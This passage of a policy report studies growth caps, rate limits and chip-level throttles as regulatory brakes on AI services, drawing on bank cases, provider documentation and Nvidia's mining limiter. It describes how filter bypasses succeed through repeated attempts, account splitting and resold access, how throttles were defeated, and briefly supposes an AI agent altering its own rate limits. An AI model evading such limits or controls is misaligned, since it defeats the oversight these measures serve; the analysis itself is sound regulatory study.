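A cap on total assets counts a dollar of idle cash the same as a dollar of risky loans, which gives a bank a reason to hold less cash and more of whatever pays best. Wells Fargo cut its cash and expanded its reverse repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. Regulators measure the riskiness of a bank's assets by giving riskier ones more weight. Wells Fargo's risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of its total assets in 2018, while other large US banks did not become riskier by this measure. But the increase was small, and over the seven years of the cap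 the figure lagged behind those of its rivals, so the cap did not make Wells Fargo reckless.

A bank can also earn fees by making loans and selling them, since sold loans no longer count towards the cap. Christopher Marinac, a bank analyst, expected Wells Fargo to keep more of its loans once the cap ended instead of having to sell them. The bank also sold entire businesses, including its asset management arm and a $10 billion portfolio of student loans. Scharf said the bank would have sold them anyway and that the room this made under the cap was only an added benefit.

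A limit on the number of customers creates a different incentive, to favour rich customers, because each one uses up no more of the allowance than a poor customer. N26's revenue rose 27 percent in 2023, and Stalf said its priority had shifted from growth to the profitability of its customers. Wells Fargo, whose cap counted dollars instead of people, also started a service for wealthier customers, but it kept small depositors because they accept lower interest. Whether a growth cap favours the rich therefore depends on what the regulator counts and which customers bring in the most profit per unit counted.

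### Counting growth and judging repairs

It is fairly easy to check whether a bank is within a growth cap. N26 knew how many accounts it opened each month. Wells Fargo already reported its total assets on a standard form every quarter, and the Federal Reserve applied the $1.95 trillion limit to the average of two quarters. If the bank's assets were $1.92 trillion in one quarter, they could reach $1.98 trillion in the next. Averaging left room for a brief surge in deposits, but during the pandemic executives still met online every day to keep the bank under the limit.

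Deciding when to lift the cap was much harder, because nobody can count good management. Wells Fargo scored its executives from 1 to 100 on each repair and made them redo low-scoring work. The bank and the Federal Reserve still spent months settling what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. Outsiders could not judge the bank's progress because such reviews are confidential. Greg Baer, who led a trade group for large banks, asked the Federal Reserve to explain where Wells Fargo stood or lift the cap. He also questioned how stopping a bank from opening branches made it safer.

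Baer represented banks, but his question is a good one. An unauthorised account with hardly any money in it adds almost nothing to a bank's assets, so Wells Fargo could have opened millions more without reaching the asset cap. The cap was a weak safety brake against the original abuse, though it did stop a badly controlled bank from growing. It was mainly useful for pressing the bank to fix its controls. N26's cap on new customers suited its problem much better, because those customers were a direct source of the risk.

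The regulator also has little reason to hurry. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, pointed out that the Federal Reserve lost nothing by keeping the cap on Wells Fargo. If it lifted the cap and another scandal followed, people would blame it, while any delay hurt the bank and its customers. BaFin's approach was better in one respect, because its order allowed it to loosen the limits gradually as N26 made progress. But it raised the monthly limit only once, by 10,000, before removing it completely.

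### A growth cap on an AI service

A cap on new accounts would spare an AI provider's existing customers, but it might not hold down volume for long. If the average customer starts to use AI agents and sends twice as many requests, volume doubles without any new accounts. A cap on total use would prevent this, but the provider would have to ration its existing customers as their needs grew, much as Wells Fargo turned away deposits.

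The providers' likely responses resemble those of the banks.

| What the regulator caps | What a bank can still do | What an AI provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | Choose the most profitable applicants and sell more to existing customers | Give the places to large companies and encourage heavier use |
| Total size | Move into assets that pay more, or sell loans to others | Favour the most lucrative requests, or let another company host the model |

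A cap on an AI service should cover every copy of the model that the provider supplies commercially, including copies that run on other companies' computers. If a regulator caps the number of accounts, it would also need a rule for accounts that many employees share.

Neither cap would do much to reduce harm from people who already use the service. Regulators fined Wells Fargo $250 million in September 2021, more than three years into its cap, and cited continuing problems in its mortgage business. On an AI service, attackers who already had accounts would keep them, and others could try to buy existing accounts. The regulator would also need measures that affect current users, such as blocking accounts or improving filters.

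For the same reason, a growth cap restricts a new model more than an established one. Commerce suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. A cap on new accounts at that point could have kept most potential users away from the model, provided it also stopped Anthropic's existing customers from switching to it. The same cap on a model that had been popular for a year would leave nearly all of its use in place.

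A growth cap makes the most sense when a provider's safeguards cannot keep up with its new users. Suppose one new account in 100 looks suspicious enough for a person to investigate, and the provider's staff can investigate 2,000 such accounts a month. They can then handle 200,000 new accounts a month, and anything above that adds to a backlog. A regulator could set the cap at 200,000 and raise it as the provider hired more investigators or improved its software. The provider would have a reason to fix the problem quickly, and both it and the regulator would know what the fix required.

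The regulator would also have to move faster than the Federal Reserve did. If the market for AI doubles in a year, a company barred from growing ends the year at half the size it could have reached. To limit this damage, the order could raise the cap automatically on a set date unless the regulator explains in writing what the company still has to fix.

AI regulators may find some repairs easier to test than bank supervisors do. If people can get past a filter, a tester can try 1,000 known bypasses before and after the repair and count how many succeed each time. The test will not cover undiscovered bypasses, so the regulator may still want to raise the cap in stages after the provider passes.

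## Rate limits that AI providers already use

BaFin and the Federal Reserve designed each of their growth caps for a single bank. An authority that wanted to limit an AI service could start with existing controls, because the large providers already limit how much every business customer can use their services per minute. These limits mainly serve the providers' own needs, and most are currently far too loose to work as a safety brake.

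### How a token bucket works

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company enforces its limits with a token bucket. The "tokens" are permits, not the pieces of words that a model writes. Each customer has an imaginary bucket that holds a fixed number of permits. The service adds permits at a steady rate until the bucket is full, removes one for each request it accepts, and refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

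Suppose the bucket holds 10 permits and gains one every second.

| Time | Permits in the bucket | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

By the last row, the customer has waited 20 seconds and would have 23 permits, but the bucket holds only 10. This limit prevents customers from saving up permits overnight for a huge burst in the morning.

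If the bucket starts full, the customer can get at most 10 + *T* requests accepted in *T* seconds, which is 70 in a minute and 86,410 in a day. The bucket's size limits bursts while the refill rate controls volume, so if an authority halved the bucket without changing the refill rate, the daily maximum would fall by only five requests.

A simpler method is to count requests and reset the counter at a fixed time. Google does this with its daily limits for the Gemini models, which reset at midnight Pacific time. But a customer can use up one allowance just before the reset and the next one just after it, so a limit of 60 a minute would allow 120 requests within a second or two. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which leaves almost no room for a burst.

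The same method can limit the amount of text instead of the number of requests, so a long prompt uses more permits than a short one. Anthropic estimates the length of the input when a request arrives, corrects the estimate later, and counts the output as the model writes it. A customer who goes over the limit gets an error message, often with the number of seconds to wait. At OpenAI, failed requests also count towards the limit, so repeatedly resending them makes the wait longer.

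### Who and what the limits cover

Anthropic sets rate limits for each organisation, which can set lower ones for its own teams. OpenAI limits organisations and the projects within them, but not individual users. Google limits projects, so creating more access keys for the same project does not raise a developer's limit. A company that builds an app on one of these models may have a million users sharing a single limit, and OpenAI advises such companies to cap each user's usage and review anyone who exceeds the cap.

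Limits also differ by model and function. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5.5 its own allowance but makes Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share one. It also sets separate limits for overnight batches, faster processing and creating agents. An organisation can create up to 300 agents a minute. An authority could therefore order a provider to restrict agents, for example, without restricting ordinary chat.

The table compares Anthropic's published limits with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. All figures are per minute.

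| Model | Lowest standard tier | Highest published tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 combined | 4,000 requests; 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens | 13,000 requests; 4 million input and 800,000 output tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 requests; 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens | 13,000 requests; 10 million input and 2 million output tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5,000 requests; 1 million tokens | 15,000 requests; 40 million tokens |

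An organisation on Anthropic's lowest standard tier can send 4,000 requests a minute, which in theory allows 5.8 million a day. It would reach the tier's spending cap of $500 a month first. Google may limit customers on its first paid tier to spending $10 every ten minutes, and at that rate they would reach the tier's $250 billing cap in just over four hours.

Customers can get around Anthropic's limits on input tokens by reusing input that the service has stored from an earlier request, a practice called caching, because the limits do not count cached input. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80 percent of its input comes from the cache. If an authority cut that limit to 1 million, the customer could still process 10 million by raising the cached share to 90 percent. An order meant to reduce the work that a model does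 would have to count cached input too, or limit output.

OpenAI also restricts how fast a customer's traffic can grow. Its rule of thumb is that a customer who has reached 1 million input tokens a minute should add no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that rate, going from 1 million to 10 million takes about an hour and a half. OpenAI can refuse requests that arrive too suddenly, even from customers who are well within their other limits. As a safety brake, this small growth cap would give staff time to look at a sudden surge while barely affecting customers whose use is steady.

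### How ready these controls are

In September 2026 Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Six of them monitor what a service does, seven verify that the information about it is true, and seven restrict it. Ansari rated each on a scale of four:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | A major provider already runs the underlying technology | 15 |
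| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Nobody has a working version in production | 1 |

Rate limiting is in the first group because all four large providers Ansari examined already use it. Ansari considers rate limits a main tool for domestic regulation but only a supporting one for international agreements.

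The rating "deployable now" describes the technology and does not imply that the control would stop anyone in particular. Ansari based the ratings mostly on the providers' own documentation. A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, although both raters judged the same kind of evidence.

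Ansari assessed how well each mechanism would stop twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in their resources and in whether they develop, deploy, use or retrain a model. Ansari judged rate limits adequate against users and deployers with few resources, partly effective against those with more, and not applicable to developers or people who retrain models.

No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Seventeen were inadequate and three, including rate limiting, were partly effective. Nearly all the mechanisms rely on a company to run the model honestly, report what it is doing and apply its own filters. A state can run a model on its own computers and control the reports, filters and limits itself.

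Ansari gives rate limits partial credit on the grounds that even a state would have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This seems generous, because a government with a model's weights and enough chips does not need anyone else's platform. Ansari marks down most of the other mechanisms for that same reason. The partial rating is easier to defend for a government that still needs to rent some of its capacity.

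Providers also already use delay as a sanction. Ansari reports that Anthropic's safeguards team can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access for breaking the company's usage policy. These penalties form a private enforcement pyramid, but Anthropic has not fully published the criteria for each step or documented a way to appeal. A regulator that adopted the same penalties would have to publish full criteria and provide a documented appeal process.

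### How a limit slows repeated attempts

A rate limit can work as a safety brake when an attacker has to try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 0.1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one attempt works is 9.5 percent after a hundred attempts and 63 percent after a thousand. It reaches 50 percent after 693 attempts, which take about seven days at a limit of 100 a day.

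With 50 accounts, the attacker can make 5,000 attempts a day. If the limit spreads these evenly over the day, as a small token bucket would, the attacker reaches even odds of success in 3.3 hours. If each account can use its daily allowance all at once, the attacker needs only the time it takes to send 693 attempts.

An attacker reaches even odds of getting past the filter after roughly 0.69 ÷ (*p* × attempts per account per day × number of accounts) days, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Halving the rate limit doubles this time, as does repairing enough of the filter's weaknesses to halve *p*. But the lower limit also affects every customer who comes near it, and the attacker can offset it by doubling the number of accounts.

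The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely quite true. An attacker may learn from failures, making later attempts more likely to succeed, or repeated attempts may fail for the same reason. Suppose nine of ten methods never work and the tenth works 1 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 0.1 percent, but an attacker who picks one method at random and uses it for a thousand attempts succeeds only about 10 percent of the time. Trying each method a hundred times brings the chance back up to 63 percent. The formula is a better guide to persistent attackers who vary their methods than to careless ones.

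The limit of 100 a day is also far below anything in the providers' tables. Few companies could work with 100 requests a day, so a provider could hardly impose it on everyone. Counting only the requests that a safety filter flags would be more practical. A programmer who triggers three false alarms a day would never notice a limit of 20 flagged requests, but someone probing the filter would reach it quickly. This doesn't help with attempts that the filter fails to flag, and a provider would still have to stop people from opening more accounts.

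### Account splitting and resold access

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a large case of account splitting. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own claims about companies it competes with.

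The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. An organisation on Anthropic's lowest standard tier may now send that many requests in ten seconds, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the copying would also have stopped most paying customers.

Much of the traffic went through resellers, who open many accounts and sell access to people who cannot or do not want to buy it directly. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Resale makes a limit harder to apply because the provider sees only the reseller's accounts, and a reseller may spread one person's requests across many accounts or send many people's requests through one.

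The same problem now affects cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, which no provider can limit, and others used illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For these attacks, improving the targets' security would probably help more than slowing the models.

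A provider can respond to account splitting by applying one limit to all accounts that appear to belong together. If it links 50 accounts and gives them a joint allowance of 100 attempts a day, the attacker from the earlier example again needs seven days. The provider will sometimes link strangers by mistake, for instance because they work in the same building, so it should tell customers when they share a limit and let them object.

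A rate limit, like a growth cap, has to cover copies of the model on other companies' computers. Amazon and Google offer Claude models to their own cloud customers and manage their own quotas, so an order to Anthropic alone would leave those quotas unchanged.

### Identity checks, privacy and access

Checking identities makes account splitting more expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and after each failure there is a 1 percent chance that the provider detects the attacker and closes the account. The attacker then has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding with each account before it is closed, and needs 11 accounts on average. If an account costs $10 to set up, the attack costs about $110. If identity checks mean that the attacker has to pay a real person $200 to open each account, the attack costs about $2,200, which would deter a petty criminal but not an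 intelligence service.

Ansari similarly rates identifying customers and tracing their requests as adequate against users with few resources, partly effective against those with moderate resources, and inadequate against those with the resources of a state.

Identity checks reduce privacy because they connect a name to the questions a person asks. People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and notes that it is unsettled how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws allow. Providers already hold much of this information. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, although some approved customers can have their content left out. Google's cloud service keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Fable.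 If an authority required identity checks, a leak of these logs would be more harmful.

The checks would also exclude some people with good reasons to use the service. Not everyone has an acceptable identity document, and a dissident may have one but be afraid to show it.

Providers make it harder to evade limits with multiple accounts by making customers earn higher limits, though this only partly solves the problem. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raise their limits as they build up a history. To reach Google's highest tier, a customer must have spent $1,000 and waited 30 days since its first successful payment. Getting fifty accounts to that tier would require $50,000 and a 30-day wait, although the money also buys cloud services. The method needs no identity documents, but it favours people with money, and a criminal can steal an established account.

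A reasonable compromise is to give users a small allowance without identity checks and require checks for high limits or for risky functions such as searching software for vulnerabilities. The small allowance should refill slowly, and linked accounts should share it. An attacker could still combine the allowances of many accounts, but if each unchecked account allows five attempts a day, matching the 5,000 attempts in the earlier example would take 1,000 accounts instead of 50.

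### What customers pay for speed

The prices that providers charge for faster or slower answers help to estimate how much customers lose when an authority slows a service. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the same models at several speeds. Its *Fast mode* describes the service called priority processing until July 2026. A still faster service followed in August.

| Service | Price compared with standard | What the customer gets |
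|---|---|---|
| Batch | Half | An answer within 24 hours |
| Flex | Half | A slower answer, or a refusal when the service is busy |
| Standard | Full price | An ordinary answer |
| Fast mode | Double for most recent models | Up to 2.5 times the speed |
| Ultrafast | Six times | Up to 14 times the speed |

The speed in the last row comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which is about one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The price comes from CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, which lists OpenAI prices checked in October, and may be for a different model.

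Suppose a programmer sends GPT-5.6 Sol a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets back 1,000. At the promotional rates that OpenAI guaranteed until 21 November, the request costs 6 cents at standard speed, 12 cents in Fast mode and 3 cents in a batch. If the standard answer takes 25 seconds, Fast mode could reduce that to 10. The programmer would pay 6 cents more to save 15 seconds, or $14.40 per hour saved.

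This is cheap compared with a programmer's wages, so it makes sense for anyone waiting for the answer, but much less sense for an agent working overnight. Buyers of Fast mode must value the time saved at its price or more, while most customers who know about the option and don't buy it probably value the time at less. Customers who could use batches but pay the standard price must value an immediate answer at 3 cents or more on this request. The average value across all customers can't be read from these prices, and part of the batch discount reflects the provider's savings from using idle chips.

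Because providers price faster tiers separately, a mild order could withdraw only the fastest tiers and leave standard speed alone. Most people who chat with a model would not notice. An agent that must take its steps one after another could slow down a lot, because text that takes the model one hour to generate in Ultrafast mode might take 14 hours at standard speed. An inspector could easily check compliance by trying to buy the faster service.

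The cost to the provider would be moderate. Suppose the AI service from the discussion of deterrence, which earns $4 million a day, gets a tenth of that from a fast mode at double the standard price. If every fast customer moved to standard speed, the provider would lose half of that $400,000, or $200,000 a day. It would take 100 days to lose the $20 million it gained from the breach, and longer if standard requests are cheaper to serve. The provider might also owe customers compensation. Some of OpenAI's business contracts, for example, provide credits when answers miss their speed targets. An authority should say whether its order releases the provider from such promises.

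### How people react to slower answers

The classic experiments on delay come from search engines and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (2009), Google's Jake Brutlag reported that users made 0.2 to 0.6 percent fewer searches when the company secretly delayed their results by 100 to 400 milliseconds. The effect of the longest delay grew from 0.44 percent in the first three weeks to 0.76 percent in the next three, and some of it remained for weeks after Google restored normal speed. In the same period, Microsoft's Bing found that a two-second delay reduced queries per user by 1.8 percent and revenue per user by 4.3 percent.

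There is little reason to trust Google's result as a guide to how longer delays would affect AI use. If it held for such delays, ten extra seconds would reduce use by about 15 percent. But a search user in 2009 expected links almost instantly and could try another search engine for free. Someone who asks a model to write a report expects to wait, and many people choose settings that make a model think for longer.

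People may even prefer a short delay in conversation. *Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) compared a customer service chatbot that answered almost instantly with one that waited longer before more complex replies. People found the slower chatbot more human and were more satisfied with it. The delays imitated a person typing, so the result is weak evidence about a wait of a minute. The chatbot was also much simpler than current models.

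The effect of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on the task, and a provider could measure it more accurately than anyone could estimate it from old experiments. Before imposing a long restriction, a regulator could have the provider delay a small random share of requests and record how many customers used the service less, switched to a faster tier or left. A test of only a few days could miss some of the effect, because people in the Google experiments took weeks to change their habits.

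## Speed limits built into chips

A provider's rate limits are software on its own computers, so a regulator that relies on them must trust the provider. An AI agent with wide access to those computers might also find a way to change the limits. Some researchers therefore propose building a throttle into the chips. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*.

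Ma and colleagues wanted a control that people could tighten gradually as their suspicion of a model grew, because a full shutdown would also stop harmless work. A model on a slowed chip takes longer to produce the same answer, which gives people time to investigate. The operator could maintain speed by switching to a weaker model, which Ma and colleagues also count as a success, but it is one only if the weaker model can't do the same harm.

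### Four ways to slow a chip

A language model processes the prompt in a stage called prefill and generates the answer in a stage called decode. During prefill, the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it loads. During decode, it has to reload the model's parameters for every token but does little arithmetic with them, so the speed of decode depends more on how quickly the chip can load data.

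The chip keeps most of its data in a large, slow main memory. A smaller, faster cache holds copies of data that the chip's processing cores have used recently. Each core also has its own small memory, called shared memory because many calculations within the core share it. Ma and colleagues tested ten ways to restrict this system and chose four.

| Control | What it does | Cut in prefill speed | Cut in decode speed | Added flip-flops |
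|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Closes part of the cache to new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Makes each request to the cache wait | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Lets each core read fewer parts of its memory at once | 63% | 17% | None |

The cuts in speed are for the deepest setting, which leaves one-eighth of the resource or makes the delay eight times as long. All four controls together would need about 26,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, which is very little on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

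These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, running one typical calculation from each phase. The choice of control greatly affects how much a request slows down. Suppose a request normally takes 20 seconds, with 2 seconds of prefill and 18 of decode. At the deepest setting, the cache delay would stretch it to about 92 seconds, and the smaller cache to about 29. For an agent that reads long documents and writes one-line answers, the smaller cache would cause the greater slowdown.

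Two controls used together usually slow a chip less than their separate effects would predict. If each halves the speed and they act independently, the chip should run at a quarter of its normal speed. With most pairs it ran faster than that, because the second control adds little delay to work the first has already delayed. Some pairs slowed the chip more than predicted. In prefill, for example, a smaller cache makes the chip use main memory more often, so slowing main memory as well had a larger effect.

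Each control switches in a single clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. It needed about 5,000 cycles after the deepest cut in shared-memory access and 5,000 to 7,000 after a cut in cache bandwidth. After a cut in cache size, it needed about 80,000 cycles, because data in the closed part stays usable until the chip replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 million cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake. Ma and colleagues could not time the cache delay this way, because their measure of progress did not fully capture the slowdown in decode.

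The tests also included six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The three cache controls slowed these programs much less than they slowed the AI calculations. Restricting shared memory also spared most of them but slowed one physics simulation considerably. Turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

This is an advantage over a shutdown, but the controls can only distinguish language models from other software, not dangerous uses of a language model from harmless ones. If a hospital's model ran on the same chip as a suspicious agent, both would slow down.

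### From one chip to a whole service

Ma and colleagues estimated the effect on a complete answer by adding up simulated times for the main calculations in three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The pattern was the same as before. One part of decode was much less sensitive to the cache delay, but it took up only a small share of the total time. The estimate omits smaller calculations and communication between chips, so it is not a measurement of a working service.

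A provider might be able to avoid some of the slowdown by changing how many requests it batches together. The cache delay works best on small batches and the other three controls work best on large ones, with the changeover at a batch size between 512 and 1,024 in the calculation tested. A provider facing only a cache delay could try using larger batches, if it had enough memory. To prevent this, whoever set the throttle would need to adjust several controls together.

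The study does not test whether an operator could make up the lost speed with more chips, but the operator could probably restore total output this way. If a throttle cuts 1,000 chips to a fifth of their speed, they do the work of 200, and the operator can make up the difference by adding 4,000 throttled chips or 800 similar unthrottled ones. Export controls have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the US limits on selling advanced chips do not themselves prevent buyers from pooling weaker ones.

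As with added latency, the operator could not offset the slowdown of a single long task by running more work in parallel, because the task's steps must happen in order. The operator could still move the task to a chip that has no throttle.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nobody has manufactured a chip with these four controls, but Nvidia once sold graphics cards with a speed limiter. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy its cards, partly because other people wanted them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned new coins when their computers guessed a number before anyone else's did. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half, while games would run at full speed. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, so the limiter helped it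 sell different products to the two groups.

Nvidia had said the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that operates the card) would check one another to stop people from removing the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter.

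Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The cards accepted it because Nvidia had signed it, and it had no expiry date, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

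In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of three other cards. It labelled the boxes and did not slow cards that people already owned, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. In February, PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* had called the same policy fair and suggested that slowing cards after their sale could have had legal repercussions. A government that ordered a chipmaker to slow AI chips already in data centres could likewise expect complaints from their owners.

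Mining software gradually recovered up to 70 percent of the cards' full speed. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it could unlock some cards completely, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested one of the faster cards in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The card made 77 million guesses a second with the limiter and 108 to 110 million without it, so by then the limiter cut mining speed by about 30 percent instead of half.

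A newer version of the limiter, on two other cards, lasted only a little longer. By 19 May 2022, NiceHash had recovered 90 percent of the cards' mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Nvidia removed the limiter that October, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

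It is unclear whether the limiter got more cards to gamers while it lasted. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, found that four of Nvidia's cards resold for 154 to 257 percent of their launch prices between June and September 2021. The prices of the two that gave miners the best value rose and fell with the price of Ethereum's currency. Miners were evidently still affecting the market, but chips were also scarce generally, and Wilson did not compare cards with and without the limiter.

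Miners had good reason to keep trying. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day, so losing half of that on 10,000 cards would cost a miner $25,000 a day. The owner of a large AI data centre would gain far more from removing a throttle.

The mining case is a better argument against throttles that depend on software than against throttles in general. Once somebody had written a bypass, every miner could download it. Someone who defeats a circuit by physically altering it has to repeat the work on each chip, and Ansari thinks even a government would find this impractical for thousands of chips. The greater danger from a government is that it might introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip produced.

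Ma and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter the chip and that no software can access the controls, but something must still send the signal that turns on the throttle.

### Who holds the trigger

Ma and colleagues leave detecting danger to other researchers and suggest two ways to connect detection to the throttle. The chip could recognise dangerous behaviour itself, which would require a much better understanding of what happens inside AI models. Or a trusted authority could send the chip an order with a cryptographic signature that proves who sent it.

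An owner who doesn't want the chip slowed can simply block the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore describes an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off-switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed one that would put thousands of small security circuits in each chip:

1. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
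2. The authority approves further use by signing that number. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks a part of the chip that the chip needs in order to work.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that an expired licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. A one-hour job would then take 100 hours, which for most customers is little different from a shutdown. The controls that Ma and colleagues designed could make the drop much gentler.

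The drawback of a licence is its slow response. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that chips keep working if their connection to the authority fails. But a chip that has just renewed a three-day licence can run at full speed for three days after the authority decides to slow it down, even though the throttle itself takes microseconds. A one-hour licence would be a much better safety brake, but a fault at the authority could then slow hospitals and banks within the hour. If the provider cooperates and the danger comes from its own model, a direct order makes more sense, as long as the model cannot interfere with the order.

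Petrie deliberately leaves open who should approve licences, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries. If several governments shared the power, the voting rule would determine how many refusals it takes to slow the chips. Suppose five governments hold keys. If all five must sign each renewal, one refusal is enough, but if only three must sign, it takes three refusals.

Ansari reports that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and expects many countries to reject a switch controlled by the few countries that produce advanced chips, chiefly the United States. The limits on computing power that H.R. 9917 mentions would not need such a switch, because the company would reduce its own capacity.

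Nvidia opposes remote controls in its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them a gift to hackers and points out that its chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may not want chips that another government can disable. But the risk of hacking is real, and Petrie discusses it too. A thief with the signing keys could approve unlimited use, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. If expired licences only slowed the chips, losing the keys would do less damage.

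### Chips already in use

Ansari judges that off-switches and remote slowing both still need research and development, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, if chipmakers started in January 2027, remote slowing would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise expects older chips to stay in service long after new ones include such controls.

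During those years, a government could ask cloud companies to rent fewer chips to a particular customer. Ansari considers this ready to use now, because cloud companies already restrict customers' access. It would not affect developers that own their chips, and a customer could rent from a company in another country.

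## What the cases show when set side by side

The cases below come from different industries and had different aims, but several problems appear in most of them. None of the cases involves a government ordering an AI company to slow its service.

| Case | What it restricted | Purpose | Who bore the cost | How compliance was checked | Main way around it | Effect on rivals | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
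| Claude Fable 5 | All use of the model, in practice | Safety brake, partly a sanction | Customers and Anthropic | Anyone could see that the model was offline | Other models with similar abilities | Small gains, partly for other reasons | After 19 days, with a new filter and promises to the government |
| IEX and TSX Alpha speed bumps | Incoming orders | Protecting market makers | Fast traders and, on Alpha, some large investors | The exchanges ran the delay themselves | Trading elsewhere | Alpha's rivals gained market share | No planned end |
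| American copyright alerts | Some household connections | Penalty | Everyone in the household | Left to the internet providers | Other ways of pirating | Unknown | After a few days per household |
| Russia and Twitter, 2021 | Twitter's traffic | Penalty | Twitter's users, and through them Twitter | Central equipment; outsiders measured speeds | VPNs | Unknown | Partly lifted after Twitter removed most of the posts |
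| N26 | New customers | Brake during repairs | Rejected applicants and investors | Monthly count of accounts | More profitable customers | Rivals could sign up the people it turned away | After almost three years |
| Wells Fargo | Total assets | Pressure to repair controls | Shareholders and some corporate customers | Quarterly reports | Selling loans, shedding costly deposits | Rivals grew and took corporate deposits | After seven years, when the regulator accepted the repairs |
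| AI providers' rate limits | Requests and text per account | Sharing capacity, preventing abuse | Heavy users | The provider's own software | Account splitting | Heavy users can go to a rival | Still in force; customers can earn higher limits |
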